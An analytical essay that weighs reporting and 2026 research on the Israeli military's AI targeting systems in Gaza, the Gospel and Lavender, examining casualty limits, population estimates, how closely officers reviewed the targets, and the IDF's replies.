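The Guardian reported that each target's file gave the number of civilians a strike was likely to kill, so the researchers who prepared a strike on a suspected militant's home knew that number in advance. A former senior military source told the paper that an algorithm estimated how many people were still in a building and rated the building green, yellow or red, "like a traffic signal". An official involved in earlier wars believed that the IDF now bombed the homes of suspected Hamas members whatever their rank.

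If these claims are true, the military foresaw many of the civilian deaths. That alone doesn't make the strikes unlawful, because the laws of war permit an attack that will kill civilians if the expected deaths are not excessive in relation to the military advantage. A careful army would also keep an estimate of civilian deaths in every target file. It is harder to establish how commanders used the estimates.

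### How a casualty limit opens files

One of +972 Magazine's sources said that when the general directive is "Collateral Damage 5", officers may strike every target whose file predicts five or fewer civilian deaths. The official from earlier wars used the same phrase for the mark on a single house, and said that such a house "would not always be approved", but only if the military knew that a senior Hamas commander lived there. Someone therefore still had to decide whether killing that commander justified the predicted civilian deaths, whereas a general directive covers all the files with one decision.

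Suppose the target bank holds the homes of ten suspected fighters, and their files list predicted civilian deaths of 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15 and 20.

| Limit per strike (invented files) | Homes the military may strike | Expected civilian deaths if it strikes them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 10 | 7 | 30 |
| 15 | 9 | 57 |
| 20 | 10 | 77 |

Raising the limit from 5 to 15 adds four homes and quadruples the expected deaths, because the extra homes are the crowded ones.

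The limits reported for this war are much higher than five. Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum on constitutional law, summarised testimony from six anonymous intelligence officers that the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths when targeting one low-ranking fighter and more than 100 when targeting a senior one. A source for the 2023 investigation had already said that the number of civilian deaths permitted in a strike on a senior figure had risen from dozens to hundreds.

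A limit on civilian deaths per strike also does not limit the total. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. At 15 civilians for each member, the rule would in principle allow 450,000 civilian deaths, about a fifth of the population. Commanders plainly did not use the full allowance, but it was the number of targets they struck that limited the total, and the Gospel's purpose was to supply more targets.

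### Counting the people inside

Public information about the data gives reason to doubt the Guardian source's claim that the measurement behind the traffic signal was "very accurate". In October 2023 Israeli officers showed journalists a map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks, each coloured by how much of its population had left. Human Rights Watch reports that the system estimated the positions of phones from the masts they could connect to, and that the Guardian later published more details of it. The traffic signal may therefore be this map or a finer version of it.

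A block-by-block map of phone activity can't show how many people are in a particular house. Gaza had about 2.2 million residents, or roughly 3,500 per block. If four-fifths of the phones leave a block, a building that housed 20 people should hold four on average, but because families tend to stay or leave together, it may hold all 20 or nobody. Israel had also cut the power lines into Gaza, so a phone that drops off the network may belong to someone who can't charge it rather than someone who has fled.

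In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found related data in the source code of the IDF's evacuation website, where the military had apparently left it by mistake. The population figures for the 620 blocks matched a ten-year-old census. The organisation could not confirm how the military used the figures.

The estimates could be worse for high-rises. A source with deep knowledge of power targets told +972 that the people who compiled the target files assumed a full evacuation, so expected deaths "would always be zero". If commanders used such files in 2023 without first evacuating the building, the estimate was worthless. On 31 October, a strike without warning destroyed the eight-storey Al-Mohandseen building in the Nuseirat refugee camp, in the area to which Israel had told people to flee. Journalists estimated it killed more than 150 people. Residents said displaced families were sheltering there.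 A file compiled before the war would not have counted them. It is not known whether the Gospel recommended the building as a target.

Another source told the magazine, "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home." That is probably too strong, because the testimony is much better evidence that the files contained an estimate than that the estimate was accurate. A commander who relied on an estimate that was far too low did not foresee all the deaths, but the law also required him to take feasible precautions, including checking the estimate.

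### What precision means

The IDF had promised precise strikes with little harm to non-combatants. In the Guardian's report, Richard Moyes pointed instead to "the widespread flattening of an urban area with heavy explosive weapons". Senior officers had sometimes described the bombing in similar terms. On 9 October the IDF's spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy", and the air force's Omer Tishler told reporters that the force had attacked whole neighbourhoods on a large scale and not surgically. UN satellite analysis later found that about 193,000 buildings, or 78 per cent of all structures in Gaza, had been damaged by July 2025.

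The destruction is strong evidence against the claim that harm was minimal, but it doesn't show that the bombs missed their targets. Even accurate bombing can destroy a city if the military targets enough buildings.

Accuracy in this narrow sense also doesn't show whether the military chose the right target. On 10 October a strike on an apartment building in Gaza City's Sheikh Radwan neighbourhood killed 40 people, most of them women and children. Amnesty International found that a Hamas member lived on an upper floor but was not at home. The bomb may have landed where the pilot aimed it, and the address may have been correct, but the strike missed its apparent target.

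An attack that kills its target may also kill too many other people. In 2002 a one-ton bomb killed Salah Shehade, the head of Hamas's military wing, along with his wife, his daughter and 14 other civilians. After the outcry, the air force used a quarter-ton bomb on a meeting of Hamas leaders in 2003, and they escaped. Commanders had accepted a greater risk of failure to spare the neighbours, a decision that depended on how many deaths they would tolerate and had little to do with the bomb's accuracy.

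If the military attacks three times as many targets a day as in 2021, each attack must kill a third as many civilians to keep the daily toll the same. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that greater precision became a reason to use more force. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) similarly argues that terms such as "surgical strikes" and "precision targeting" make violence easier to justify.

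The early figures suggest that attacks became deadlier as well as more frequent. According to UN data in the +972 investigation, 312 families had lost ten or more members by 11 November 2023, against 20 families in all of the 2014 war. The military had attacked two to three times as many targets as in 2014, so such losses were about six times as common per target. Ground fighting and the crowding of displaced families into fewer homes may explain part of the rise, but it is still hard to reconcile with a promise of minimal harm.

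The share of fighters among the dead is less certain. Of the 14,800 dead in Gaza's count at the start of the truce, about 10,000 were women and children, while the Israeli army estimated that it had killed 1,000 to 3,000 militants. Together, the figures imply between four and 14 other deaths for each militant. They don't cover exactly the same deaths, because Gaza's count left out some militants buried in tunnels or under rubble. Israel long disputed Gaza's count, but Ben Daniel notes that Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a toll of about 70,000 in January 2026. That total covers more than two years of war, and nobody can say how many of those deaths came from strikes on targets that the Gospel recommended.

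### What the Lavender reports changed

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, April 2024) reported that the army used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its sources were six intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked directly with AI targeting. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible strikes. In the first weeks of the war, officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was a man.

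The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. At that rate, it would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list. At 20 seconds per person, one officer could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked men and alerted officers when the men entered their family homes.

In light of this testimony, the sources for the Guardian's 2023 report were most likely describing Lavender, or an earlier version of it, four months before its name became public. Davies and colleagues had written that systems such as the Gospel played a critical role in building lists of people the military had authorised its forces to assassinate. They also mentioned a database of 30,000 to 40,000 suspected militants, which was about the size of Lavender's list.

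The Guardian's wording wasn't exactly wrong, because it allowed for other systems, but readers would naturally have thought that the Gospel selected people as targets. According to later accounts, including Human Rights Watch's, Lavender selected people, while the Gospel selected buildings.

The line between the two systems is less clear for homes, because a list of people with their addresses is also a list of buildings. The 2023 sources said that the Gospel recommended the homes of suspected militants, and the 2024 sources said that Lavender marked homes along with their occupants. Lavender may have supplied names that the Gospel or an analyst then matched to houses, which would reconcile the two accounts. However, no published document traces a strike through both systems.

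Some later descriptions probably credit the Gospel with too much. Human Rights Watch lists the system's four categories of target as tunnels, other military sites, family homes and "power targets" such as high-rises. The list seems to come from the +972 investigation, which used those rough categories for everything that Israeli aircraft had struck. The magazine's sources tied the Gospel to homes but did not say that it picked the high-rises. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) says the system also locates bridges and power installations.

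The bombing of family homes predates both systems. In the 2014 war, five years before the division opened, strikes on homes killed 606 members of the families inside, and a UN report called the practice "a new pattern". In 2023, the officials described the extension of that practice to large numbers of junior members, which required the military to know where they lived.

### The IDF's answer about Lavender

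In a response to the Guardian that it also published, the IDF called the system in question "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It said analysts must independently verify each target.

The IDF's denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a tool "for finding new terrorists." Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The IDF may mean that a person makes the final identification. If so, its statement is compatible with software that scores people and refers them to an analyst, which is most of what the officers alleged.

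In its response, the IDF defended the legal rule that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target, so it did not rule out strikes on junior fighters. It rejected "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes", but the 2023 report had not alleged anything on that scale. Rank still matters under the law, because killing a junior fighter usually brings a smaller military advantage and therefore justifies fewer civilian deaths.

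The accounts conflict most sharply over casualty limits. The IDF said that it weighs the expected harm and military advantage of each target individually rather than deciding categorically. This contradicts the account of "Collateral Damage 5", unless commanders both assessed each strike and applied a ceiling. Records of any strikes they refused even though the expected deaths were under the limit would help settle the matter.

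The response also said that a clear majority of the munitions were precision-guided, and that aircraft computers calculate where to release the others. Two of the officers had said that attacks on low-ranking militants typically used unguided bombs. Both statements could be true if most bombs were used on other targets. Even a bomb that lands where it was aimed can kill relatives who are in the house with the target.

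### The evidence of 2026

In June 2026 the computer scientist Rainer Rehak and the international lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock published *Automating civilian harm*, a legal analysis of Lavender. They explained it in the netzpolitik.org interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Lavender scores everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for their likely closeness to an armed group, based on statistical similarity to known militants. The military sets a threshold and everyone above it becomes a target, so lowering it produces more targets even if nobody in Gaza has acted differently.

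Rehak and Woodcock conclude that using such software leads to systematic violations of international law. Their argument is strongest on the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians, because a person can resemble a militant without being one, and the law presumes that a person is a civilian. But the paper relies on the earlier journalism for important facts about the system, so it does not independently confirm them. In the German version of the interview, *Automatisierte Todeslisten* (2026), they call for such systems to be shut down immediately.

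Rehak goes further in a summary for the Bits & Bäume conference (2026), saying that the systems' actual goal is to produce civilian harm. A high tolerance for error shows that commanders accepted such harm, but proving that they sought it would require evidence of their orders and motives, which a scoring method can't provide.

Rehak says there is "much less information" about the Gospel, which he describes as classifying buildings by use, from homes and businesses to military sites. The criticism of Lavender applies only partly to the Gospel, because a satellite may photograph a rocket launcher, whereas membership of a secret organisation usually has to be inferred. But when a home becomes a target because of who lives there, a mistake about that person also makes the choice of building wrong.

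Testimony from inside the military reached a much wider audience through *NAZA*, a documentary directed by Abraham and Rachel Szor and co-produced by the Guardian. Its title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026, and the Guardian made it free online on 7 December, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026).

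Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. One officer described hundreds of cases in which he knew a family was going about its evening, with a television on or a baby crying, and then cleared the strike. The directors conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional, and that in many cases the supposed target wasn't there. The officer's account is direct evidence that deaths were foreseen. It is less direct evidence for the conclusion about the purpose of the whole campaign, though he also said he had understood "that the objective is to destroy".

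The film's sources may overlap with those of 2023. Abraham and Szor say they published some of the testimony almost immediately, in reports for +972, Local Call and the Guardian, but they don't identify which reports. Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) also describes the film as drawing on earlier investigations. The seven sources of 2023, the six of 2024 and the film's 24 could therefore be between 24 and 37 people. Complete overlap is unlikely, because everyone in the film took part in the current war and some of the 2023 sources spoke about earlier wars.

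The film's accounts of strikes on homes support what the 2023 sources said about foreseen deaths, but they do not show which software first suggested a house as a target. netzpolitik.org connects the film with Lavender, and i24NEWS summarises its argument as a claim about AI tools in general, so it is not mainly evidence about the Gospel.

The IDF disputes the film's ratios of civilian to combatant deaths and says it never approved a strike expected to kill anywhere near 500 civilians. That denial doesn't rule out strikes expected to kill 100 or 200, which would match the earlier testimony. The IDF also objects that the interviews mostly concern early intelligence work and reveal little about the later approval stage, where lawyers and specialists in limiting civilian harm take part. This objection is reasonable and also applies to much of the 2023 testimony.

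The Guardian replies that some interviewees took part in final approval, and that it checked their accounts against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. The newspaper is defending its own film, but documents are a better check than more anonymous interviews. The IDF has not released casualty figures for the disputed strikes or said how often officers overrode the AI tools.

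Ben Daniel's essay, which +972 published on 30 November 2026, makes the broadest claim for AI's importance. It opens with an exchange first reported by the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Two days into the war, Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, told ministers that the military had hit 1,500 targets from the air. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi said that the army did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets," and told him to bring down buildings.

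According to Ben Daniel, AI closed the gap between what the government wanted and what the army's procedures could supply, and it allowed officers to present mass bombing as thousands of separate, lawful decisions. His legal point is a good one, because the IDF's main defence is that it assesses every strike individually, and thousands of strikes can each pass that test without anyone assessing the campaign as a whole.

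His claim that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI is less well supported. He groups the tools for finding people with those for finding places, so the essay does not show what the Gospel alone contributed. The exchange with Halevi also shows that the demand for destruction came first. In the opening days, the military met much of it with power targets, which staff could find without AI.
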